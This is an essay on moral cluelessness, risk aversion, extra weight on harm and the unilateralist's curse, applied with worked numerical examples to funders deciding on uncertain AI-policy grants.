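In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman objected to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Most of an act's consequences lie in the far future, where nobody can foresee them, so a consequentialist seems to have no justified view on whether one act's total consequences are better or worse than another's. Philosophers call this cluelessness.

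*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites a report by Max Tremmel, a priest in Passau, that his predecessor as the cathedral's director of music had once saved Adolf Hitler, then a boy, from drowning in the Danube.

Ordinary acts can have large consequences too. In her 2016 article *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both then get home at slightly different times, and they delay other people by a few seconds on the way. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

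Greaves argues that such effects spread, because each changed life changes others, although some philosophers had hoped the effects would fade. The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will be about 8 units from zero on average after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000.

Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past. But she thinks we can still compare the two acts by their expected value. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. These possibilities cancel out, so helping has the higher expected value because it gets the old lady across safely.

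Lenman doesn't accept this, because it relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one. The principle can give contradictory answers. If all someone knows about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle gives a 50% chance that it is red when the options are "red" and "not red", but a 10% chance when the options are ten colours. Greaves agrees that the principle can't hold without limits, but thinks some limited version must be true, since people rely on one whenever they draw conclusions from a medical trial. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a forum reply to Lenman, argues more simply that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved, and that not knowing the distant future is no reason against it.

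Greaves sees a more serious problem when people have specific reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. Mogensen cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The children it saves may have children of their own, which would increase the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they balance.

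*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between these cases and the old lady's, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Whoever is right, the example grant's chance of harm is complex in Greaves's sense, because the specialists who put it at 50% have in mind particular ways the grant could backfire. An optimist can't cancel these out by imagining that the grant might also do some unspecified good.

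### Using a range of probabilities

Greaves suggests that when the evidence is this unclear, a rational person might hold a range of probabilities at once. The funder would keep every probability from 10% to 50%, without treating any one of them as correct. Mogensen combines this idea with the "maximality rule", under which someone may choose any option unless another option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range.

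Under this rule, the funder may either make the example grant or do nothing, because the grant is better than nothing at 10% and worse at 50%. The funder may also choose either the example grant or one that is sure to produce 25 units. But a grant that is sure to produce 35 units would rule out the example grant, which is worth at most 30. So a funder can sometimes reject one grant in favor of another without knowing whether the rejected grant would do more good than harm.

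Mogensen uses the rule to argue that someone who only wants to do the most good need not prefer giving to malaria nets over giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. Either donation might very slightly change the chance of human extinction. So many people could live in the future that even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might matter more than the lives that the nets save. If nets make extinction slightly more likely at even one probability in the range, the donor may choose either charity.

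He begins to extend the argument to work aimed directly at preventing extinction, including work on AI, because there is little good evidence that it succeeds. But he admits that his case rests largely on intuition and that he can't prove the range must be so wide.

The maximality rule can also permit a foolish pair of choices. Mogensen borrows an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which someone is offered two bets on the same event. One bet wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The other does the reverse, so anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. If the chance of the event could be anything from 30% to 70%, neither bet is clearly worth taking by itself, and the rule lets someone decline both. A funder could make the same mistake with two grants if one would help only when faster AI progress is dangerous and the other only when it isn't. The funder would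 do better to judge such grants together.

Someone who plans ahead and always chooses the option with the best worst case would take both bets. But they would also refuse the example grant, because its worst case is −10 units and doing nothing is worth zero. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such extreme pessimism.

The funder also has to choose where the range ends. The example grant is better than nothing if the highest reasonable estimate of harm is 39%, but the answer is undetermined if it is 41%. A funder who can't choose between 10% and 50% can hardly be sure of a difference of two points. Mogensen mentions that probabilities could belong to the range by degrees. This would blur the ends of the range, but the funder would still have to decide how much blur to accept.

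### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The specialists' range covers only the harms they have thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that many important consequences have not occurred to anyone, and that people understand the rest too vaguely to judge how good or bad they would be. For example, someone might estimate the chance that badly aligned AI systems take over, but a takeover could lead to a huge number of different futures, some much worse than others.

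*Cluelessness*, a 2026 summary by DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, restates the argument in three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs an argument that it has better expected consequences overall, at least in a loose sense. Second, someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such argument. Third, everyone's understanding of the total consequences of every act is that coarse. The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. Because people still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

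One reply is that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out, since nobody knows which outweigh the others. DiGiovanni answers that each consequence people discover should change what they expect of those still unknown. If researchers keep finding new ways for a policy to backfire, for example, it would be odd to assume that the consequences they haven't found are evenly balanced.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, gives a less drastic account of the predicament, in which people can have a single probability that is fragile, meaning that new evidence could easily change it. A funder could then act on a 20% estimate of the chance of harm while admitting that a month of research might raise it to 45%. According to DiGiovanni, Lewis also argues that people's intuitions about what does the most good need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following.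 DiGiovanni replies that nobody can check such intuitions against the total consequences, and that success in forecasting near-term events is weak evidence that the intuitions work on this scale.

Others object that people also make everyday decisions without a precise model of the consequences, so the argument would imply that they are clueless about all of those too, which nobody believes. DiGiovanni allows people to trust their judgement when they understand how an act produces its effects and have often succeeded in similar situations. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, and Mogensen himself think some acts are so obviously better for the world than others that the argument must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which announced a 2026 contest for critiques, said there had been little public response to DiGiovanni and no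 definitive critique.

DiGiovanni's two conditions are useful even to someone who rejects his conclusion. A malaria charity meets both for its effects over the next few years. An AI law would meet neither, even for a funder who cared only about people alive today, because nobody has watched many such laws succeed or fail. The field's record also gives him some support, since within a few years specialists have reversed their views on chip subsidies and on which texts to train models on. But these reversals also show that people can discover some of their mistakes, which is a reason to keep investigating.

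### Guessing, suspending judgement and bracketing

A funder who acts on a best guess might take the middle of the specialists' range, 30%, and value the example grant at 10 units. That is above zero but well below the illustrative funding bar of 25. But the middle depends on whom the funder happened to ask. A slightly more worried group, with answers from 25% to 60%, would have moved the middle to 42.5% and the value to −2.5 units.

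Greaves thinks it may be right to settle on a probability and act on it. She points out that governments deciding whether to go to war and people deciding whether to have children also face strong arguments on both sides, with no agreed way to weigh them. Most people live with some arbitrariness in such decisions, and she doubts that altruists have a better reason to feel paralysed.

Someone who suspends judgement considers the example grant neither better nor worse than doing nothing. This gives the funder no more reason to refuse the grant than to make it, because the consequences of refusing are just as unclear. The funder has to decide on other grounds, such as a promise to the applicant. DiGiovanni suggests that some people might instead save their resources until the situation is clearer, if they can justify saving without arbitrary guesses.

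*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to act without guessing, which is to set aside, or bracket, the people for whom one can't tell which option is better and decide by the effects on everyone else.

They illustrate this with the two charities. Malaria nets give 10 units to the child they save, and granting a wish gives 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if natural resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but could be from 30% to 80% if the donor pays for nets. The wish is then worth 6 units, while the nets could be worth from −60 to 15, so comparing the totals doesn't show which is better. Bracketing leaves future generations out of both totals, so the nets are worth 10 units and the wish 1, and the donor should buy the nets.

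But setting people aside one at a time can give bad results. Suppose option A gives 20 units to either Ann or Ben, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives 10 units to whichever of them A leaves out, and 1 unit to Carol. A is sure to produce 20 units in total, and B only 11. But nobody can tell which option is better for Ann or Ben individually, so someone who sets them both aside will choose B for Carol's sake. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, who get more in total under A, so Kollin and colleagues choose A.

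Even this version can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each trade and end up where they started, with less money. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having people judge whole plans in advance. They concede that their rule may not always recommend gathering more information, even when that seems plainly sensible. This is a serious drawback for funders, who can often investigate first.

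Bracketing leaves people out along with everything they might gain or lose, so the funder cannot use it to ignore the example grant's uncertain harm and count only the benefit. If the harm and the benefit would both fall on everyone whom an AI catastrophe threatens, bracketing also removes all 40 units of expected benefit. The funder would then have to decide by smaller effects that are easier to assess, such as less data theft if the grant happened to improve companies' security.

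Kollin and colleagues accept that their approach favours work with near-term benefits. One participant in the discussion under *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper, expects that work on AI risk would be hard to justify over the best animal welfare projects under this approach. The same participant warns that people may also miss important effects on those they haven't bracketed, so even the near-term comparison may be unclear.

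For a grant like this one, a provisional best guess seems the most reasonable of the three responses, because it uses the available evidence and gives the funder a reason to improve it. The range is still worth recording, because research only has to establish whether the chance of harm is at most 15%, where the grant meets the bar, or above 40%, where it does net harm.

### Fear of making things worse

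Even if the funder trusts the original 20%, a one-in-five chance of leaving the world worse off may feel like too much. Risk aversion is normal with money, and many people would rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100. But an altruist has to ask what is at risk. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference to how good it is.

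Greaves explained the distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing human extinction, because one person's contribution has only a minuscule chance of changing whether it happens. But someone who is risk-averse about how the world goes may have a strong reason to do this work, since extinction is one of the worst outcomes.

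Thinking about the difference one makes is usually harmless, as Greaves said in a talk on the paper, because it directs attention to what a person can control. But it can cause trouble when combined with risk aversion. Suppose that if nobody acts, the world has an even chance of being worth 0 or 100 units. One person could act to turn the 0 into 101 and the 100 into 1. The world would then have an even chance of being worth 1 or 101 units, which is plainly an improvement. But a risk-averse person might refuse to act because of the 50% chance of making the world 99 units worse.

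Greaves and her co-authors say this violates stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. It is hard to see how someone who cares only about the world could prefer the dominated option.

The same attitude can lead a group to a result that is worse by everyone's standards. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. Suppose a hundred funders each consider a separate grant like the one in the example, and all decline because none will accept more than a 10% chance of making things worse. Together they give up an expected 2,000 units, and if the grants were independent, there was almost no chance that the set would have done net harm.

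*Better difference-making views* suggests ways to repair the attitude. One is to sort each option's possible outcomes from best to worst before comparing them. In the example with 0 and 100, this means comparing 101 with 100 and 1 with 0, so acting is better by one unit in both comparisons and the reason to refuse disappears. Another is to stop using inaction as the default baseline for measuring the difference people make. Oddly, under most of these repairs, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available.

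People may also care about their own part in events for reasons other than benevolence. A surgeon who kills a patient by mistake usually feels worse about it than about an equally bad death in another hospital. This is understandable, but the feeling is mainly about the surgeon's own role, and a charity spending money to benefit others should probably give that kind of concern little weight.

### When many grants share one assumption

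The case for tolerating failures in a large set of grants depends on whether the failures are independent. The standard deviation of one example grant is

√(0.4 × 100² + 0.2 × 100² − 20²) ≈ 75 units

For a hundred independent grants, the mean grows a hundredfold to 2,000 units, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold, to about 750. A net loss would be more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and its probability is about 0.3%, compared with about 15% for ten grants.

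These figures are wrong if the grants all rest on the same strategic assumption. For example, if they all aim to slow AI development and slowing it turns out to increase the danger, each additional grant would make things worse.

Suppose, as before, that the 20% chance of harm consists of 15 percentage points from achieving the goal and 5 from careless execution. Then there is a 15% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and all hundred grants do harm. If the assumption is right, the grants succeed or fail independently.

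| How the hundred grants are related | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 2,000 | 750 | 0.3% |
| 15% chance that a shared assumption is wrong | 2,000 | 5,070 | 15% |
| All have the same outcome | 2,000 | 7,480 | 20% |

Every row has the same expected value, so a funder who cares only about the average can ignore the difference. But for a funder who is risk-averse about the world, the second row is much worse than the first because it includes a 15% chance of losing 10,000 units, a loss that is practically impossible with independent grants.

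A much weaker connection between grants also matters. If r is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total for n grants is

75 × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

With a hundred grants and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is about 2,470 units, more than three times the figure for independent grants. However many grants the funder makes, the standard deviation of the average grant never falls below about 24 units, which is more than its mean of 20.

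Splitting the grants evenly between two assumptions makes the worst outcome less likely but a net loss more likely. If each assumption has its own 15% chance of being wrong, the chance that all hundred grants do harm drops to about 2%. But if either assumption fails, its 50 grants lose 5,000 units, while the other 50 gain only about 2,100 on average. The chance of a net loss rises to about 28%, although the typical loss is much smaller. A funder needs many separate assumptions to get close to the safety of the first row.

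The same calculation applies to a whole community of funders. If a hundred organisations have read the same arguments and trust the same few experts, they may all be making one large bet, even if they look diversified. Pooling can protect them against incompetent grantees and bad luck, but it protects them much less against having chosen the wrong goal.

### If harm counts for more than benefit

Most people think it is worse to injure a stranger than to fail to prevent an equally bad injury. Many non-consequentialists, who think that more than consequences matters morally, hold that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. If each unit of harm counts w times as much as a unit of benefit, the example grant is worth

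0.4 × 100 − w × 0.2 × 100 = 40 − 20w units

If harm counts twice as much as benefit, a grant with a 40% chance of success breaks even at a 20% chance of doing equal harm. If harm counts ten times as much, the grant breaks even at a 4% chance of harm. The specialists' estimates of that chance range from 10% to 50%. With harm counted double and success worth 100, the grant's value could therefore be anywhere from +20 to −60.

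Making more grants reassures someone who fears a net loss, but not someone who gives extra weight to harm. Of a hundred independent grants like the example, about 20 will do harm, and at least one almost certainly will. Making many grants therefore turns a risk of harming someone into a near certainty, which matters if benefits to some people can't simply cancel harm to others.

It is less clear whether the funder would be the one doing harm. If a funder pays for a campaign that persuades legislators to pass a law, and officials then apply it badly, many people would hold the officials mainly responsible. But this is at most a reason to stop giving the harm extra weight, which would make the grant worth 20 units again. The harm is just as bad for the people who suffer it when the funder is several steps away, so an altruist can't count it as zero.

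#### The paralysis argument

Cluelessness creates a problem for anyone who gives harm extra weight. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) claim that this weighting, combined with the long-run effects of everyday acts, implies that people should do as little as possible.

Driving to a shop to buy milk delays other people and changes which children they conceive, so it affects who lives, and what they do, for centuries. Suppose these effects include an expected 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 units of benefit. A consequentialist can treat them as cancelling out and decide based on the value of the milk. But if harm counts double, the effects amount to a net harm of 1,000 units, which the value of the milk is too small to outweigh. The same reasoning counts against almost everything else a person might do.

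An obvious objection is that staying at home also changes the future. Mogensen and MacAskill think this misses the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, on which their opponents rely. *Paper summary*, an account of the article, describes the extreme case, in which a person freezes in place until they starve and merely allows the far future to happen. Critics reply that people who starve themselves are still part of the chain of causes. Mogensen and MacAskill are sceptical. They concede there may be a better way of merely allowing the future, but suspect it would be about as undesirable.

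A defender of the asymmetry could instead give extra weight only to harm that the person has a specific reason to expect. The driver has no such reason, and can imagine an equally plausible disaster from staying at home. A factory owner who poisons a river does have one, even without knowing who will drink from it. This seems to be the best reply, and it still gives extra weight to the example grant's harm, because the specialists can describe how the grant might backfire. It is harder to apply to consequences that people can only partly foresee, as with many effects of AI policy.

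Another possible reply is that most of the distant harm comes about through other people's free choices. If the drive to the shop changes who is born, and one of those people becomes a murderer, the murderer is to blame. But some of the harm will come from accidents and disease, where there may be nobody else to blame, and the argument still holds if there is enough of that harm.

The defender might also say that people can complain about harm only if an act makes their own prospects worse. Driving to the shop gives each future person as much reason for hope as for fear. The example grant would pass this test if everyone it might harm were twice as likely to benefit from it. It would fail if the benefits went to one country and the harm to another, so a funder who accepts this reply should ask who bears the risk. The test is hard to apply to people who would never exist without the act, since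 they have no other prospects to compare.

Mogensen and MacAskill instead prefer to avoid paralysis by accepting a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run. If distant harm counts against everything a person does, only very large expected benefits for the future can outweigh it. But accepting this duty means giving up much of the freedom to live an ordinary life, and that freedom attracts many people to non-consequentialist views.

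None of these replies shows how much extra weight harm should have, and there is no agreed figure. A funder can avoid choosing one by working out the weight at which a grant breaks even. The example grant breaks even when harm counts twice as much as benefit. If precautions costing 5 units halve the chance of harm, the break-even weight rises to 3.5. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that harm counts less than 3.5 times as much as benefit.

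## Who should decide when any one group could act alone?

Specialists put the example grant's chance of harm anywhere from 10% to 50%. If five funders each trust a different specialist, the one who trusts the 10% estimate will value the grant at 30 units, above the illustrative bar of 25, and pay for it. The other four can't prevent this by refusing to fund it. The project goes ahead on the group's most optimistic estimate, which is also the one most likely to overstate the grant's value.

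When several people or groups could each act alone in a way that would affect everyone, and each relies on their own estimate of whether the action would do good, harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one person had to, and the animals destroyed large areas of farmland.

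The curse arises even though everyone in the model cares only about the common good and is as likely to underestimate a project as to overestimate it. This happens because the person with the highest estimate decides whether the project goes ahead. As the group grows, the average of many independent estimates gets closer to the project's true value, but the highest estimate moves further above it. In the optimizer's curse, one funder judges many projects and overrates the one that looks best, whereas here many funders judge one project and the funder who overrates it most acts.

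### Five funders and one project

Suppose a project would do 1 unit of net harm. Each of five funders estimates its value with an independent error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A funder approves the project if the estimate is above zero, which takes an error of more than +1. The chance of that is about 16%, so each funder gets this project right 84% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five approves it is

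1 − 0.841⁵ = 58%

At least one of five competent, well-meaning funders would therefore pay for this harmful project more often than not. With ten funders the chance is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%. Only the size of the harm relative to the errors matters, so the result would be the same for a project worth −20 units if the errors had a standard deviation of 20. The curse is weaker for projects that are obviously bad. For a project worth −2 units, the chance that at least one of five funders approves is 11%, although with twenty funders it is still 37%.

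If the project needed a majority of the five, they would fund it only about 3% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still for harmful projects, but it would also block many good ones, because whoever had the most pessimistic estimate could veto them. All five would approve a project that does 1 unit of good only 42% of the time, compared with 97% for a majority.

Bostrom and his co-authors argue that the same curse applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve a member's national interest, but others may come from an honest mistake about what the resolution would do.

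| Who decides | Chance of funding the project worth −1 | Chance of funding the project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| One funder chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

If half of all projects are worth +1 and the other half −1, letting any one group act alone gains an average of 0.21 per project considered, the same as requiring unanimity. A majority vote gains 0.47, close to the 0.5 that perfect judgement would gain.

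If a unit of harm counts more than about five times as much as a unit of benefit, requiring four approvals out of five is better than requiring three. Requiring all five is rarely better still. It cuts the chance of funding the harmful project from 0.3% to 0.01%, but it also cuts the chance of funding the good one from 82% to 42%. Harm would have to count about 150 times as much as benefit to justify it.

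AI development can suffer from both forms of the curse at once. Any one developer can release a dangerous model, and a slowdown that needs every leading developer fails if one refuses. Commercial interest explains much of this behaviour, but the curse would remain without it, because a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger will release too early and refuse to join a slowdown.

### Ways to lift the curse

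Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the excess of unilateral action and blocking. This doesn't mean always following the majority, and they describe several ways to apply the principle.

The most obvious remedy is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If the five funders averaged their estimates, they would fund the harmful project about 1% of the time and the good one about 99% of the time. But funders don't always know who else is considering a project, and some information is too dangerous to share. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and have to decide whether to publish, but they can't consult widely without revealing the discovery. People may also still disagree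 after sharing everything, as Muehlhauser found in AI governance.

A funder who can't talk to the others can still correct its own estimate of a project's value, much as sensible bidders do in an auction. The winning bidder has probably overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than they think it is worth. A funder's approval changes the outcome only if nobody else would approve, so the funder should ask what it would believe about the project if everyone else had a lower opinion of it.

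In one version of the model, the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With two funders, each should approve only projects that it values at 0.54 or more, and with four the threshold rises to 1. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. If five funders all used this threshold without communicating, at least one would fund the project worth −1 about 8% of the time and the project worth +1 about 95% of the time.

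The correction is hard to use because a funder needs to know how many others are considering the project, how large their errors are and how much projects really differ. It also fails if others don't use it. If four of the five use the higher threshold and the fifth approves anything it values above zero, the chance of funding the harmful project rises from 8% to 21%.

The third approach is to let the group decide. Each person keeps their own opinion of the project but acts on the group's decision. Letting only the tallest person decide would cut the chance of going ahead with the harmful project from 58% to 16%, but nobody would accept such an arbitrary rule. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and conventions where these prevent people from acting alone, or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, people can imagine one and go ahead only if they think a majority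 would approve. They will often overestimate how many others agree with them, but the exercise still restrains people who know they are optimistic.

In 1974, American microbiologists agreed as a group to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing the work. The agreement was possible partly because scientists in the field knew one another. National laws help less when a project affects the whole world, because the country that views it most favourably is likely to allow it.

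### When the funders share a mistake

All these figures assume that the funders' errors are independent, which is unlikely in a small field. The table shows how the figures change if any two funders' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Who decides | Project worth −1, independent errors | Project worth −1, correlated errors | Project worth +1, independent errors | Project worth +1, correlated errors |
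|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 41% | Over 99.9% | 98.5% |
| A majority | 3% | 11% | 97% | 89% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 1.5% | 42% | 59% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because five similar funders are less likely to include one who is far too optimistic. But they also make voting much less effective as a remedy. If the errors were identical, every rule would give the same result as asking one funder, with a 16% chance of approving the harmful project.

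Adding more funders doesn't solve this. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that when errors are correlated, a majority vote has a minimum error rate however large the committee is. By the paper's formula, an unlimited number of funders with an error correlation of 0.5 would still approve the harmful project about 8% of the time.

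Li and Hai tested the theory on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which had to approve or reject items in tasks such as checking facts and reviewing computer code. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and repeated votes by the same model were usually almost identical. Choosing a voting threshold based on the harm from each kind of mistake reduced losses, and allowing for correlation reduced them a little further. The results show that a large committee can contain few independent opinions, but they don't measure how correlated funders' errors are, because the tasks had known answers and the voters were AI models.

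Correlation also strengthens the case for strict rules. With a correlation of 0.5, requiring all five approvals beats requiring four once harm counts about 6 times as much as benefit, rather than 150 times. Li and Hai add that if judges' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality. This could happen in AI safety if a bad project appealed to an assumption that everyone in the field shares.

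The first group to act may also be more likely to be wrong. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) models agents that gather evidence until they are confident enough to decide. When their evidence partly overlaps, the first agent to decide is more likely to be wrong than the others. A funder that commits to a new goal before anyone else should perhaps check whether it has better evidence than the others or was just convinced sooner.

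A participant in the forum discussion *issues with centralised grantmaking* suggests recruiting grantmakers from different countries and academic backgrounds so that they have different blind spots. This is probably more useful than adding another funder that consults the same experts. It also helps if funders write down their estimates before they discuss a project, because discussion can spread one persuasive person's mistake as easily as it spreads good evidence.

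### Who should have a vote

A group of funders might agree with one another because the group includes nobody the project would harm. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a project that any one of three people could carry out. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it harmful. A vote among the three would approve it. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone affected, or to everyone with enough expertise to judge, but don't settle on either.

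Restricting the vote to those able to act can also bias it toward action. Some people can't act only because they thought the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. This seems a serious problem for AI, because people who thought frontier models were too dangerous to build mostly didn't start companies to build them. A vote among the heads of those companies would leave out many of the people who judged the idea most harshly. Even if the executives voted honestly and independently, the majority view among them might not match what informed people as a whole believe.

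There is also a reason to exclude groups that could act alone but won't abide by a shared decision. If one of five countries wants to vote on a project but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the vote would restrict only the other four. Excluding that country is fairer and gives it a reason to commit to the result. But it may still be able to carry out the project, so the vote would protect the other four only against their own mistakes.

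Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, is a hard case for the principle of conformity. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. If the vote had included the American public, or opponents of the war around the world, Ellsberg might have won. The result depends on who votes, and the principle includes no rule for choosing the voters.

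*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also warned that the principle makes it easier for groups that already have power to act together, and society may prefer that some of them can't. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any one of whom could destroy it by leaving. An agreement among a few AI companies or large funders is much more respectable, but outsiders have some of the same reasons to worry about whose interests it will serve.

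### How much the curse matters in practice

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, accepted the argument but thought it mattered less than it seems to. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he argues that institutions in many fields already control the problem, often without anyone having heard of it. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on for further tests, because the later stages exist largely to find such dangers. Entrepreneurs who overestimate their ideas can still be good for society, because most bad products fail before they do much damage.

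Armstrong would worry about the curse in three situations. The first is a small chance of a disaster so large and rare that institutions have no practice in preventing it. People have little data on such disasters and must rely on models, so their estimates vary more, which makes the curse worse. The second is weak regulation, as when companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s and governments had little ability to control pollution. The third is new technology, especially when a large company can give it to so many people at once that officials can't easily withdraw it. He named future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

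His reply shows that the curse is most dangerous where nobody can catch a mistake later. Funders therefore need to worry much less about a speculative research paper, which other researchers can criticise or ignore, than about publishing instructions for a dangerous capability. A campaign for a new law falls in between. Legislators will examine the proposal and can repeal a bad law, but repeal is slow, and a badly run campaign may discredit other people's work before anyone corrects it.

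#### Would rational actors correct for it?

Another reply is that rational people would expect the curse and adjust their estimates, so it affects only people who don't. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree in theory, but adjusting is harder than it sounds. A funder that likes a project might reason that its decision matters only if the other four refuse, that they would refuse only if they disliked the project, and that it should therefore refuse too. But if all five reason like this, they will refuse every project, whatever they think of it. Their refusals then contain no information about the project, so each funder has only its own opinion to rely on.

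The solution is for everyone to be somewhat more cautious without always refusing, as with the threshold of 1.13. Suppose instead that each funder has only a favourable or unfavourable impression, with no estimate to compare with a threshold. The impression is right 84% of the time, and good and bad projects are equally common. If the funders can't communicate and all follow the same strategy, each does best by acting on a favourable impression about 46% of the time, perhaps by drawing lots. They would then fund the harmful project 32% of the time, down from 58%, and the good one 92% of the time. A majority vote does much better on both. So this reply shows that acting alone isn't always a mistake, but it doesn't give funders a reason to avoid talking to each other when they can.

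#### Has acting alone mostly been good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record favours people who act without permission. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Semmelweis, who advocated hand-washing. People already face strong pressure to conform, with penalties ranging from lost funding to imprisonment, and a principle of conformity would add to that pressure. The essay argues that people who want to stop a project should point to specific harms instead.

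Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this. They wrote that "it is not at all clear" that following the principle would have made things better in the past, because much progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. The 2013 version went further and called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church.

They offer several explanations. People may remember successes better than failures. The curse may also have offset an excessive respect for authority, so removing only the curse would have left people too timid. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. If the success of thousands of inventors all depended on science and innovation being good for the world, it is closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands.

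Many of the heroic cases also don't fit the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to get it. Slave owners and Nazis didn't share Tubman's and Schindler's aims, so their opposition wasn't evidence that the rescues would do harm. Semmelweis is a better example against conformity, because his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live. The essay also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. He helped by holding back, so he is an odd example of the danger of too much caution.

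The historical argument succeeds against a general rule of deferring to the majority. But as several readers replied to the essay, it is much less reassuring about technologies whose damage nobody could undo. Society survived most of the past mistakes that people might learn from. One reader advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Under this approach, dissenters still form the independent opinions that make a vote useful, but they have to persuade someone else before they do anything irreversible.

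### What one funder's refusal tells the next

Funders usually consider a project one after another rather than voting on it, and each decides knowing little about what the others thought. If several well-informed funders have already declined a project, the next one has to ask whether it has found an opportunity they missed or is about to become the fifth funder in the example.

A refusal is strong evidence against a project only if the earlier funder thought the project would do harm. Suppose a funder considers a project equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 before studying it, and then estimates its value at 0.5. With errors of the size used above, the chance that the project is good is 73%. If the funder learns that one other independent funder judged the project harmful, the chance drops to 34%, and it should refuse. But if the other funder turns down 90% of projects for reasons unrelated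 to their value, such as a lack of staff, its refusal lowers the chance only from 73% to 72%.

In practice, a funder can often learn very little from another funder's refusal. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024), Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across, and that people could not infer the reason from the refusal alone. Most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Very often, he explained, Open Philanthropy thought a project was good but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another organisation was better placed to fund it.

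The donor may also have limits that the adviser doesn't share. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, chooses not to pursue, such as conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. A new donor who assumed these groups were passed over for low quality might miss some of the best grants available.

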